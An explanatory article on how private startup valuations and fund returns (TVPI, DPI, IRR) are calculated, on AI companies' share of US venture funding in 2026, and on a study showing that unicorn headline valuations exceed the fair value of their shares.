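# AI's share of venture capital and the gap between private valuations and cash returns

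## How a private company gets a price and how its investors get paid

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Most of it passes through funds. A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, insurers and other large investors), buys stakes in several companies, and pays out the proceeds, less its fees, as it sells those stakes. Such funds typically last at least ten years, according to a staff glossary from the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024). Limited partners can rarely withdraw early, so they wait until a company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it.

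While a company is private, no market sets a daily price for its shares. Newspapers still report that it "is worth" billions of dollars (a private company reported at $1 billion or more is called a unicorn), and funds report that they have multiplied their investors' money. These figures are based on occasional, negotiated sales of fairly small numbers of shares. In 2026 the largest valuations belong to a few artificial intelligence companies, which receive most of the money that venture investors invest, so how much of a private valuation an investor can turn into cash matters well beyond any single company.

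### The funding round

A private company raises money in funding rounds, selling new shares to a chosen group of investors at a negotiated price. The usual sequence is a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on, generally at a rising price per share.

Take a company with 100 million existing shares that sells 10 million new ones at $100 each. It receives $1 billion. Two definitions then produce the figures that reach the press:

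- Post-money valuation = price of the newest shares × all shares, including the new ones = $100 × 110 million = $11 billion.
- Pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money = $11 billion − $1 billion = $10 billion.

The new investors own 10 million of 110 million shares, or 9.1%. The earlier holders keep all their shares, but their ownership of the company falls from 100% to 90.9%, which is called dilution.

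Investors paid only $1 billion in this example. The other $10 billion comes from multiplying the 100 million older shares by the $100 price of the new ones. Nobody offered to buy the older shares at that price, and nobody knows what price a sale of that many shares would have brought. The number of new shares sold also has little effect on the valuation. If the company had sold just 1 million new shares at $100, it would have raised $100 million and its post-money valuation would still have been $10.1 billion.

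A valuation quoted without "pre-money" or "post-money" leaves the investor's share unclear. In an SEC staff example, an investor offers $250,000 at a "$1 million valuation". The investor gets 20% of the company if that figure is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

The valuation also depends on which shares are counted. In *Term Sheet Basics*, the law firm Perkins Coie calculates the pre-money valuation as the round's share price times the company's "fully diluted" capital. According to Silicon Legal's *Women in Tech Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025), that count treats every option, warrant and convertible instrument as if it had already turned into common shares, and it includes the whole employee option pool, even options the company has not yet granted. If 10 million of the 110 million shares in the example are ungranted options, $1 billion of the $11 billion valuation comes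 from shares that nobody owns.

The shares also differ in the rights they carry. Investors in a round normally receive preferred shares, which carry contractual protections. Founders and employees mostly hold common shares, which don't. The most important protection is the liquidation preference, the right of preferred shareholders to receive a set sum, usually their money back, before common shareholders receive anything. Suppose another company later buys the business for $2 billion, and all of the 100 million older shares are common. The new investors first take back their $1 billion, or $100 a share. The common shareholders divide the remaining $1 billion and get $10 a share. The $11 billion valuation counted both kinds of share at $100, which is one way investor protections inflate a headline figure. At a stock market listing, preferred shares normally convert into common shares, and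 the preference ends.

### How a listed price differs

A listed company is valued in nearly the same way. The SEC staff define market capitalisation as the number of outstanding shares times the market price of one share. Outstanding shares exclude unexercised options, so the count differs slightly from the one used for a private company. This method also applies the price of a few shares to all of them, though someone who owned a tenth of a listed company could not sell the whole stake in an afternoon at that day's price. Private and listed companies differ in how the price of one share is set.

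In a funding round, the company chooses which investors to invite and often settles the price with a single lead investor. That price reflects only the views of the keenest investors, because those who thought it far too high declined to invest. On an exchange, anyone with a brokerage account can buy and any holder free to sell can do so. Shares change hands thousands of times a day, and a bad quarter or a rival's new product moves the price within minutes. The price from a funding round stands until the next round, which may be a year or two away, whatever happens to the business in between.

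Investors who think a listed company is overvalued can also sell its shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if the price falls before buying them back to return to the lender. These sales push the current price down, so it reflects the sellers' doubts about the company's future price. Holders of private shares seldom lend them, and the company can usually block a transfer, so someone who thinks a private valuation is far too high can do little except decline to invest.

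Listed US companies must publish quarterly reports. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting them choose half-yearly reports instead, but this was still only a proposal in late November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). A private company can limit access to its figures to the investors it has invited.

A listed price can still be far too high or too low. Its practical advantage is that a holder with a modest number of shares can sell at that price. This advantage is weaker just after a listing, because existing holders have usually agreed to a lock-up, a period in which they will not sell. With most shares off the market, trading in a small fraction sets the value of the whole company, somewhat as a funding round does.

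### The routes to cash

An exit is the event that lets investors turn their shares into cash or into stock they can trade. Venture investors have four main ways of getting money out:

- **Listing:** the company's shares begin to trade on an exchange, where earlier investors can sell theirs once any lock-up ends.
- **Acquisition:** another company buys the business and pays its shareholders in cash, in its own shares or in a mixture.
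- **Secondary sale:** a holder sells existing shares to another investor, and the company itself receives no money.
- **Dividend:** the company pays its shareholders out of its own cash, which young companies that are still losing money rarely do.

Secondary sales take several forms. In a tender offer, the company organises the sale and lets employees or other holders sell at a set price. A buyer can also deal directly with a single seller, or join a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which pools several buyers' money to buy shares in one company. SEC staff say private shares are generally illiquid because they have fewer buyers and sellers than public shares and because US rules restrict the resale of shares bought outside a public offering.

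Investors can wait a long time to be paid. The BVCA, Britain's private equity and venture capital trade body, puts the average investment period at six years, compared with less than a year in public markets.

### What a fund writes in its accounts

A fund has to value its holdings even if it doesn't sell them for six years, because its limited partners need the figures for their own accounts and use them to decide which managers to back again. At each reporting date, the manager gives every holding a mark, which is the value the fund records for an unsold holding.

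Fund managers are supposed to mark their holdings at fair value, the price a seller would receive in an orderly sale between market participants on the measurement date. US and international accounting standards both use this concept. The International Private Equity and Venture Capital Valuation Board (IPEV) publishes the most widely used handbook for applying it to private companies, and venture associations in dozens of countries, including the US, endorse it. The *International Private Equity and Venture Capital Valuation Guidelines* (2022) require the manager to assume a sale on the measurement date whether or not anyone intends to sell, without an extra discount for the time needed to find a buyer. The manager cannot use a forced sale as a guide and must base the value of actively traded shares on the market price alone.

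Private shares have no quoted market price, so the last funding round is usually the best evidence of their value. The 2022 edition of IPEV's valuation guidelines warned that the price of a recent investment is not automatically fair value. Even so, many readers of the earlier editions treated it as a reasonable stand-in for some time after a round, according to Uniqus' *Raising the Bar on Private Capital* (2026). Under the revised edition published in December 2025 (IPEV, 2025), managers must estimate fair value afresh at each measurement date and may use the last round's price only as an anchor for "calibration".

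To see how calibration works, suppose the company valued at $11 billion had annual revenue of $500 million at the time of the round. Ignoring cash and debt, the investors paid 22 times revenue. Six months later, revenue has grown to $600 million, but the revenue multiples of similar listed companies have fallen by a fifth. The manager lowers the multiple from 22 to 17.6, multiplies it by $600 million and gets $10.56 billion, or $96 a share. The mark has fallen by 4% even though no one has bought or sold any shares.

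That calculation requires judgement about which listed companies are similar and whether a company growing this fast should follow them down at all. IPEV's guidelines make each fund responsible for its own valuation, so two funds can value identical shares differently. For early-stage venture holdings, according to Snook and Lewis (2026) in *IPEV Guideline Updates*, managers often check progress against milestones, and in many cases they settle on the original cost or adjust it by a percentage they judge right. Many funds also apply one share price to every class of share. Snook and Lewis accept this where liquidation preferences are unlikely to affect the outcome, but warn against it once a company's value has dropped below the capital invested in it, because earlier investors then tend to rank behind later ones and bear more of the loss.

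In the United States, a fund holding listed shares under lock-up had to value them at the full market price, even if it could not sell them for months. In September 2026 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, changed this for investment funds. The new rule requires them to take contractual sale restrictions into account and disclose the size of the discount. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB updates investment company fair value reporting standard*, the board had heard complaints that the old rule could overstate fund values and distort performance figures and management fees. The change becomes compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, as KPMG's *FASB ASU for investment company fair value reporting* (2026) sets out, though funds may adopt it earlier. Until then, two US funds with the same locked-up shares may report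 different values for them.

### Two multiples and a rate

Limited partners judge a fund mainly by three numbers. Total value to paid-in, or TVPI, is everything the fund has paid out plus its remaining marks, divided by the money its investors put in. Distributions to paid-in, or DPI, leaves out the marks:

- TVPI = (distributions + remaining marks) ÷ money paid in
- DPI = distributions ÷ money paid in

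While a fund is young, TVPI consists almost entirely of the manager's estimates. Once the fund has sold its last holding and paid out the proceeds, TVPI and DPI are equal.

Preqin, a company that collects fund returns, gives an example in its *Private Capital Performance Data Guide* of how far a fund's total value and its cash returns can diverge. After almost five years, investors in a small sample fund have paid in $1,285,000, received $990,000 and still hold stakes marked at $600,000. The fund's TVPI, which counts both the cash received and the remaining stakes, is 1.24, a 24% gain on paper. Its DPI, which counts only the cash, is 0.77, so investors have not yet got their own money back.

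DPI is the more reliable measure, though it can include distributions other than cash. A fund may give its limited partners listed shares instead of selling them, and the Institutional Limited Partners Association, a group of fund investors, counts that as a distribution in its *Performance Template Definitions* (2025). Shares that the fund still holds under a lock-up do not count, because their value remains at risk.

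The third number, the internal rate of return (IRR), takes account of time. It is the annual discount rate r at which all the cash flows, in and out, sum to zero in present value:

Σ CFₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

Here CFₜ is the cash flow in year t, negative when investors pay in and positive when they receive money. If the fund still has holdings, the calculation treats their estimated value as cash received on the reporting date. An early IRR therefore depends on estimates as heavily as an early TVPI does.

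### One holding from purchase to last sale

A fund pays $20 million for 2 million shares at $10 each. For simplicity, assume this is its only investment, it passes cash on to its own investors as soon as it receives any, and, for now, it charges no fees.

Three years later the company sells new shares to other investors at $100 each. The fund values its 2 million shares at that price, or $200 million in total. Its TVPI is now 10 and its IRR on paper is about 115% a year, but its DPI is 0 because the limited partners have received nothing.

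In year four the fund sells 0.5 million shares, a quarter of its holding, at $80, which is a fifth below the price in the last round. The sale brings in $40 million and raises the DPI to 2, so the limited partners have now received twice the money they paid in. The TVPI also depends on the mark for the other 1.5 million shares. At $100 they are valued at $150 million and the TVPI is 9.5; at the $80 sale price they are valued at $120 million and the TVPI is 8. A manager who keeps the mark at $100 needs a reason to think the $80 sale was a poor guide to the shares' value, perhaps because the block was small or the seller was in a hurry.

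Then the company lists, and its shares trade at $90 in the first weeks, while the fund is under lock-up. At the full market price, the fund's remaining 1.5 million shares are worth $135 million and its TVPI is 8.75. Under the new US rule, a 10% discount for the lock-up would bring the TVPI down to about 8.1. The DPI is still 2. By the time the lock-up ends, in year six, the price has fallen to $50, and the fund sells all of its shares for $75 million.

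| Event | Cash paid out so far | Mark on remaining shares | TVPI | DPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 2 million shares at $10 | $0 | $20 million | 1 | 0 |
| New round at $100 (year 3) | $0 | $200 million | 10 | 0 |
| Sells 0.5 million at $80 (year 4), rest still marked at $100 | $40 million | $150 million | 9.5 | 2 |
| Listing; shares trade at $90 during the lock-up | $40 million | $135 million | 8.75 | 2 |
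| Sells 1.5 million at $50 (year 6) | $115 million | $0 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The final multiple is $115 million ÷ $20 million, or 5.75. That is an excellent return for a venture investor, but little more than half the multiple the fund could report in year three. The gap arose without anyone breaking a rule or lying. Investors did pay the round's price for the shares sold in that round, but the fund sold its shares in years four and six, at the prices buyers were paying then.

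A mark can also be too low. If the shares had reached $200 by the end of the lock-up, the last sale would have brought in $300 million and the final multiple would have been 17, far above the year-three mark.

Only the IRR reflects timing. With $40 million arriving in year four and $75 million in year six, the IRR is about 40% a year. If the last sale came in year eight at the same $50 price, the multiple would still be 5.75, but the IRR would fall to about 33%.

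Fees further reduce the limited partners' return. Under the common "2 and 20" arrangement, the manager receives 2% of the fund's capital each year and 20% of the profits. Over six years, the annual fee on $20 million totals $2.4 million, bringing the money paid in to $22.4 million. The profit on the holding is then $92.6 million, of which the manager keeps about $18.5 million. The limited partners receive roughly $96.5 million, or 4.3 times what they paid in. ILPA defines net TVPI on this basis, dividing by all the money investors contributed for any purpose. The return a venture firm quotes on a single company normally leaves out these costs.

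## The share of US venture money that went to AI companies in 2026

US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 82.7% of it went to AI companies, according to the joint quarterly report from the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry's trade body. The nine-month total was roughly 44% higher than that of the best full year on record, 2021, and AI's share is the highest for any year in the dataset (NVCA, 2026). Funds rely on the price set in the latest round when they value their holdings, so investment on this scale also creates a great deal of paper value.

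### What the figure counts

Deal value is the money that companies receive in funding rounds. PitchBook's *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) includes any equity investment by an outside investor in a startup headquartered in the United States. The investor can be a venture fund, a wealthy individual, a chipmaker, a hedge fund or a sovereign wealth fund. Rounds that mix debt with equity count too, but pure loans don't. The $515.8 billion is therefore what startups received from all outside investors, which is much more than venture funds invested.

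The AI label is broad. PitchBook gives each company one or more industry tags, including a single tag for AI and machine learning. Of 15 large private companies that Stanford and colleagues list, 13 carry that tag, among them Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. A tagged company's whole round presumably counts as AI money, even if most of it pays for something else.

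Estimates for past years also change. The NVCA (2026) yearbook, published in April using PitchBook's data, put AI deal value for 2020 at $34 billion. In July Stanford and colleagues put it at $49.8 billion, so PitchBook must have tagged more of the old companies as AI or found deals it had missed. The AI share for 2024 moved from 50.9% in the yearbook to 53.8% in the July figures. A difference of two or three points between years therefore means little, but the rise since 2023 is far larger.

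| Period | All US deal value ($bn) | AI companies ($bn) | AI share | All other companies ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 12.3 | 15% | 71.4 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% | 237.4 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% | 152.5 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 95.6 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 110.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 56.8 |
| January–September 2026 | 515.8 | 426.6 | 83% | 89.2 |

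In the 2021 boom, by contrast, interest rates were close to zero, investors bought into almost every kind of company, and two-thirds of the money went to companies outside AI.

Software as a service (SaaS), meaning software that customers rent over the internet, is the closest precedent for one sector's dominance, but a poor one. Its share of deal value peaked at 55%, according to *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* by Stanford (2025), PitchBook's head of US venture research. Many SaaS companies are also AI companies, and they drove that peak. Without them, SaaS took just 7% of deal value in 2025. Stanford's data begin in 2015, so they leave out the internet boom of the late 1990s, which would be a better comparison.

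### Two companies and the rest of the sector

AI companies received 86% of the $412.7 billion in US venture money invested in the first half of 2026. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of the total. AI's high share came from both generous funding for hundreds of AI companies and a few very large investments.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the first quarter and $65 billion in the second. Together that is $217 billion, or 53% of everything US startups raised in the half-year. Taking it out of both the AI total and the overall total leaves:

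(355.9 − 217) ÷ (412.7 − 217) = 138.9 ÷ 195.7 ≈ 71%

AI companies other than these two raised $138.9 billion in six months, more than the whole AI sector raised in 2024.

According to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, the robotaxi company Waymo and the data software company Databricks. If the xAI, Waymo and Databricks rounds, about $44 billion in total, are excluded as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, AI's share of the remaining money is 63%, still far ahead of any other sector. That is close to AI's share for 2025 with every giant round included.

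AI companies accounted for 43.2% of US venture deals in the first half of 2026, compared with 43.3% in 2025. Their share of dollars jumped because of larger rounds, with no sign that investors were choosing AI companies more often.

Stanford and colleagues point out, however, that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round, so the headline figure overstated the new money. Without that $15 billion, the two companies still account for about half of the US total.

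### How the third quarter changed the picture

US startups raised $98.4 billion between July and September, less than OpenAI had raised in one round. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic closed a round on the scale of their earlier ones, so the quarter is a useful check on the 71% figure.

The NVCA's summary gives AI's share for the first nine months but not for the third quarter alone, so the quarter's share has to be calculated from the totals. AI companies raised 82.7% of the nine-month total of $515.8 billion, or $426.6 billion. Subtracting the $355.9 billion they raised in the first half leaves $70.7 billion, which is 72% of the third-quarter total. The published first-half and third-quarter totals add up to only $511.1 billion, evidently because PitchBook added about $4.7 billion to the earlier quarters after publishing them. If all of that went to AI companies, their share of the third quarter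 was 67%. The true figure is between 67% and 72%, very close to what the subtraction gave for the first half.

The pattern is similar worldwide. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, put AI's share of the third quarter at 64%, or $102 billion of $159 billion. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reported that this share was lower than in either of the two previous quarters and that total funding fell 25% from the second. Yet billion-dollar rounds became more common. A record 27 companies closed one, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second, though those 27 rounds made up only about a third of the money. The two largest, by Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, were $5 billion each.

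Investors also moved further into heavy industry. The aerospace, robotics, data centre, semiconductor and energy sectors each raised $10 billion or more in the quarter. Half of all capital went to companies less than five years old.

The third-quarter drop followed an exceptionally high first half, though some readers took it as a sign of cooling. Four quarters at the third quarter's pace would total $394 billion, still above the 2021 record.

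### Why the trackers disagree

Organisations that count venture funding disagree on both the total and AI's share of it. The consultancy KPMG (2026) counted $560.4 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026 and another $170.9 billion in the third quarter, which adds up to $731.3 billion. Crunchbase's worldwide total for the same nine months was $679 billion, according to *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

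| Tracker | Area | Third quarter 2026 | January–September 2026 | AI share, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook and the NVCA | United States | $98.4bn | $515.8bn | 67–72% (derived) |
| Crunchbase | World | $159bn | $679bn | 64% |
| KPMG | World | $170.9bn | about $731bn | not published |

Most of the gap comes from comparing US counts with worldwide ones. US companies raise more than two-thirds of the world's venture money and most of the giant AI rounds, so a US count gives a smaller total and a higher AI share. KPMG draws on PitchBook's data, and their US totals for the second quarter are close, at $144.9 billion and about $145.5 billion. KPMG's worldwide totals are 7% or 8% higher than Crunchbase's, probably because the two differ on which rounds count as venture capital.

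Estimates also differ partly because data providers don't all count the same companies as AI. Crunchbase put AI at 46% of global funding in the third quarter of 2025, Reuters reported that October. PitchBook and the NVCA put it at 64% of US deal value in the same quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025). Geography can explain part of the 18-point gap, but probably not all of it.

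Crunchbase's AI share for a given quarter can also change after the quarter ends. Its latest report puts the share 14 points higher than a year earlier, which implies a year-earlier share of 50%, but in October 2025 Crunchbase had reported 46%. Either late-reported deals or relabeled companies account for the four-point difference.

AI companies took somewhere between three-fifths and three-quarters of venture money in an ordinary 2026 quarter, and much more in the quarters when OpenAI and Anthropic were raising money. The 82.7% figure is correct for the United States over nine months, but it combines both kinds of quarter.

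### Deal counts, seed rounds and companies outside AI

The share of US venture money going to companies outside AI fell sharply in 2026 because total funding grew much faster than theirs. They raised $56.8 billion in the first half and about $89 billion over the first nine months. At that pace they would raise about $119 billion for the year, more than in 2023, 2024 or 2025, but only half of what they raised in 2021.

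Investment in rounds under $100 million stayed more or less flat, at about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026. These rounds' share of total deal value fell from 43.8% to 33.1% and then 12.5% over the same periods. The NVCA's yearbook describes 2025 as two markets that people confuse by adding them together. Without the rounds of $100 million or more, the 2025 market came to about $105 billion across some 14,900 deals, averaging $7.1 million each. The NVCA compares that to 2019 or early 2020.

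As more companies adopt the AI label, however, the group outside AI loses some of its stronger members, so a flat total for that group may leave out healthy companies that have only changed category. The companies that remain also raise money at lower valuations. The median pre-money valuation at Series A in the first half was $44 million for companies outside AI and $83 million for AI companies. In rounds from Series D onwards, the medians were $644 million and $4.25 billion respectively.

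Trackers disagree about whether the number of deals rose or fell. KPMG counted 8,440 deals worldwide in the second quarter, down from 10,277 in the first, and called it the lowest level since 2017. It counted 8,341 in the third quarter. But early counts can be revised substantially. *US AI megadeals drive global VC to USD $331 billion* (Bacudo, 2026) reported KPMG's initial first-quarter count, published in April, as 8,464, a sharp fall from 10,097 in the quarter before. Three months later, KPMG had found about 1,800 more deals and the fall had disappeared. Small rounds often come to light late, so a first count tends to show a decline whether or not one occurred. The same caution applies to the newsletter *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026), which reported a 23% fall in deals worldwide over the first nine months of the year.

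PitchBook tries to correct for the lag by estimating the deals it has not yet recorded. It estimates that US startups closed about 14,660 deals from January to September, a pace of roughly 19,500 a year, compared with 16,348 in 2025 and a record 19,699 in 2021. The estimate could be wrong, but for the United States it is better evidence than a raw early count, and it suggests that the number of deals is rising.

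Stanford and colleagues estimate that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record of more than 10,000. The median seed round fell from $3.5 million to $3.0 million, while the median rose at every later stage. They attribute this to AI coding tools making it cheaper to start a software company. The label "seed" covers rounds of very different sizes, though. The NVCA found 14 seed or pre-seed rounds above $100 million in 2025.

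Mid-stage companies that are several years old and growing, but can't present themselves as AI businesses, seem to be under the most pressure. They used to rely on crossover investors, which are hedge funds, mutual funds and other asset managers that buy private shares shortly before a listing. Rounds with a crossover investor were worth $325.1 billion in the first half of 2026, more than double the figure for all of 2025, but there were fewer of them than at any time since 2019.

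### Fewer funds raise most of the money

Venture firms' own fundraising was also concentrated in large, established firms. US venture funds raised $108.5 billion from their limited partners in the first nine months of 2026. Funds of $500 million or more took 78.1% of that, though they made up 6.0% of the funds that closed. Firms on their fourth fund or later took 88.2%. First-time funds took about 4.5%, and 81 of them closed, which puts 2026 on course for the fewest first-time funds in a decade.

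Three firms raised 48.1% of all the money that US venture funds raised in the first half of 2026. Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion, Founders Fund $10.6 billion and Thrive Capital $10 billion. The average new fund was $188.1 million and the median was $10.8 million. According to the NVCA's yearbook, ten funds took 32.9% of commitments in 2025, up from 13% in 2021.

Stanford and colleagues trace this to the shortage of cash returned to investors. Limited partners who have received little from their existing funds have less to commit, and they give it to the managers they trust most. This also explains why the median time to close a fund fell from 15.1 months in 2025 to 6.4 months in the first half of 2026. The median fell because most of the slow fundraisers dropped out of the sample, not because raising a fund became easier.

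The concentration of venture money in large funds and its concentration in AI reinforce each other, at least to some extent. A $10 billion fund can't usefully invest in $3 million seed rounds, so it needs companies that can absorb hundreds of millions, and in 2026 most of those work on AI. Some newer managers have gone elsewhere. In *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*, Robbins (2026) reported in early December that New York had overtaken the San Francisco Bay Area in the number of funds closed by emerging managers for the first time in 20 years.

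### What the concentration means

Stanford and colleagues call the move into AI structural because AI tools speed up product development and startups can build on a large company's model without training their own. If they are right, AI's share of venture money won't fall back much, because nearly every new software company will be an AI company and the label will gradually become uninformative.

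The structural argument explains why AI companies do 43% of the deals much better than it explains why they receive 83% of the money. The record number of first financings fits the argument. Cheaper software development should reduce the amount a company needs, as it perhaps has for seed rounds, but the largest rounds pay for computing power, which AI has not made cheaper to buy in bulk.

The same authors warn that reliance on one theme raises the risk of a broad correction if AI's growth or returns disappoint. Even if AI succeeds, they add, investors who fund a wide field at high prices will lose money on most of their investments, because venture returns follow a power law in which a few investments produce most of the gains. Stanford had gone further in December 2025, judging that the venture market was probably in an AI bubble. He cited the sharp rise in prices and investors' fear of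 missing out, but thought that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI might still become big winners.

Concentrating venture money in AI is riskier if AI companies would fall together. The data centre, chip and energy companies that raised so much in the third quarter depend on AI developers' spending, directly or one step removed, so they would all suffer at once if developers cut back, whatever their industry. Stanford argues that AI should not count as a single sector, and companies that make drones and coding assistants do have different customers, but the warning about concentration seems stronger on this point.

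A third view is that much of this money isn't venture capital at all. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in the PitchBook-NVCA report that her bank sponsors, compares large stakes in frontier AI companies to private infrastructure finance, with very large investments, long holding periods and an emphasis on access to computing power. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied most of OpenAI's $122 billion. The NVCA estimates in its yearbook that around 30% of AI capital in 2025 was circular, meaning that large cloud companies invested in AI labs, which spent the money on those companies' services.

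The statistic usually cited for this view is that rounds with at least one corporate investor made up 82.6% of US deal value in the first half, among deals with known investors. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it counts the whole round even if the corporation put in only 1% of the money. Rounds with a corporate investor also already made up about half of US deal value in 2016.

A better test compares what venture funds raise with what startups receive. From 2016 to 2024, US venture funds raised 41% to 94% as much each year as startups received. The ratio dropped to 23% in 2025 and was 21% in the first nine months of 2026. Funds also invest money raised in earlier years, and PitchBook leaves out foreign funds and those it classes as private equity, so the ratio doesn't measure who paid. Still, a fall that steep means most of the growth in deal value since 2024 came from outside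 traditional US venture funds.

The project-finance reading is therefore largely right about the size of the total. It explains much less of AI's lead, because AI companies still took 71% of the money excluding OpenAI and Anthropic. If the largest AI companies disappoint, much of the loss will fall on the shareholders of a few very large corporations and on sovereign wealth funds, and less on the pension funds and endowments behind ordinary venture funds. Stanford made a related argument that 2025's four largest deals had probably not diverted money from other startups, because much of the funding came from big technology companies.

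Limited partners should also distinguish AI's share of the year's new investment from its share of the investments they already own. In September 2025, AI companies were receiving about 65% of new money but made up 36.4% of the total value of US venture-backed companies. That proportion has surely risen since, as post-money valuations reached $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. The increase comes almost entirely from higher paper valuations.

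## Why headline valuations run high: a study of 135 startups

In most venture-backed companies, older shares are worth less than the newest ones because the newest investors have better contract terms. A post-money valuation nevertheless prices every share at what the newest investors paid. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) valued each share class separately at 135 US unicorns. The headline valuation was on average 48% above the value they calculated, so the typical company was worth about a third less than reported.

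The study assumed that the newest investors paid a correct price for their own shares, and calculated what that price implied about the value of all other shares. It did not test whether investors were too optimistic.

### An investor who can't lose

A simple example shows where the gap comes from. An investor pays $100 million for 10 million shares in a company, or $10 each, and the company then has 100 million shares in total. The headline valuation is $1 billion. If another company buys the business, the investor has the right to get the $100 million back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose a buyer will pay either $1 billion or $100 million, with equal probability, and that there is no interest.

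| | Sold for $1 billion | Sold for $100 million | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investor (10 million shares) | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Common shareholders (90 million shares) | $900 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Whole company | $1 billion | $100 million | $550 million |

The investor gets $100 million either way, so $100 million was a fair price. The company's expected value is $550 million, and the headline valuation overstates it by 82%. A common share has an expected value of $5, half the price in the press release.

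The size of the gap depends on how likely the bad outcome is. If its chance is 5% instead of 50%, the investor still gets $100 million in both cases and will still pay that much, but the company is now worth $955 million, so the headline valuation is less than 5% too high. The gap also depends on how the company exits. If the bad outcome is a stock market listing in which the investor must convert to common shares, the stake is worth only $10 million in that case and, at 50% odds, $55 million on average. An investor who knew this would pay $55 million, and the headline valuation of $550 million would match what the company is worth.

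### From company charters to a fair value

Investors' rights appear in a company's certificate of incorporation, a charter filed with its home state. Gornall and Strebulaev began with 147 US unicorns founded after 1994 that had raised venture money at a valuation above $1 billion between 2004 and early 2017. They dropped five limited liability companies, which file less detail, and seven companies whose charters left out essential figures, including the payments company Stripe. Lawyers and law students coded the terms by hand because commercial databases missed several important ones. The average company had eight share classes.

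The model extends the two-outcome example to a whole range of outcomes. Take an investor who puts in an amount I at a post-money valuation P, on ordinary terms, in a company that another business eventually buys for X. The investor can convert to common shares and take a proportional slice, or keep the preferred shares and ask for the money back:

payoff = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and the smaller of I and X

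When the company lists, the investor normally has to convert, so the payoff is (I ÷ P) × X. Other contract terms change the formula, and with eight share classes, the best choice for one class's holders can depend on what the holders of another class choose.

Gornall and Strebulaev then borrowed the standard method for pricing options. They let the company's value wander at random, with a volatility of 90% a year (a figure from earlier research on venture returns), until an exit that comes after four years on average. They set the chance that the exit is a listing at 65% for a company worth $1 billion, lower for smaller companies and higher for larger ones. The last step is to find the starting value of the company at which the newest shares are worth exactly what their buyers paid:

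I = average of (payoff discounted to today), over all exit values and dates

Everything in that equation except today's company value is known or assumed. The equation can therefore be solved for the company's value using the known price of a contract on it, which is the reverse of how option pricing is ordinarily used.

### What each term adds

Gornall and Strebulaev's standard case is a company raising $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, with one earlier investor of equal rank. The new shares entitle their holder to get the original investment back if the company is sold, and they must convert to common shares if it lists. These terms are about as simple as venture contracts get, yet the fair value is $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. Part of the gap comes from ungranted employee options, which are assumed to make up 5% of the share count. Without them, the overvaluation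 falls to 23%.

Many investors had negotiated more than this:

- **Seniority** puts the newest investors ahead of earlier investors as well as common shareholders.
- **A higher liquidation preference** promises a multiple of the investment, such as twice the money.
- **Participation** lets investors take their money back and then share in what remains, as if they had also converted.
- **An IPO ratchet** hands investors extra shares if the company lists below an agreed price.
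- **A veto over low listings** exempts the shares from forced conversion when the listing value is too low, which in practice lets their holders hold up the listing.

| Term granted to the newest investors | Companies granting it, of 135 | Headline above fair value when added to the standard case |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard case | – | 30% |
| Seniority over all other investors | 41 (30%) | 36% |
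| Liquidation preference above the original investment | 9 (7%) | 42% at 1.25 times, 94% at twice |
| Participation without a cap | 16 (12%), capped or not | 53% |
| IPO ratchet | 20 (15%) | 56% if it guarantees the original money, 75% at 1.25 times |
| Veto over listings below half the last valuation | 32 (24%) | 48% |

For the same promised return, a guarantee that applies when the company lists (a ratchet) inflates the headline valuation more than one that applies when it is sold (a liquidation preference). Promising investors 1.25 times their money raises the overstatement to 75% with a ratchet and to 42% with a liquidation preference. Seniority is the most common of the five protections and adds the least to the overstatement, because the standard investor already ranks ahead of the common shareholders, who own most of the company. In 75 of the 135 companies, the newest investors held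 at least one of these protections.

The size of the investment also matters. At the same $1 billion valuation, the headline valuation is 44% too high if the new investor puts in $10 million instead of $100 million, and 14% too high if the investor puts in $400 million. A small investment is easy to protect because a great deal of value ranks below it and can absorb losses.

### The results, and which companies they fit

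Gornall and Strebulaev found that the headline valuation exceeded fair value at all 135 companies, by 5% to 187%, and was more than double fair value at 14 of them. The price of the newest shares was on average 56% above the value of a common share. At fair value, 65 of the companies were no longer unicorns.

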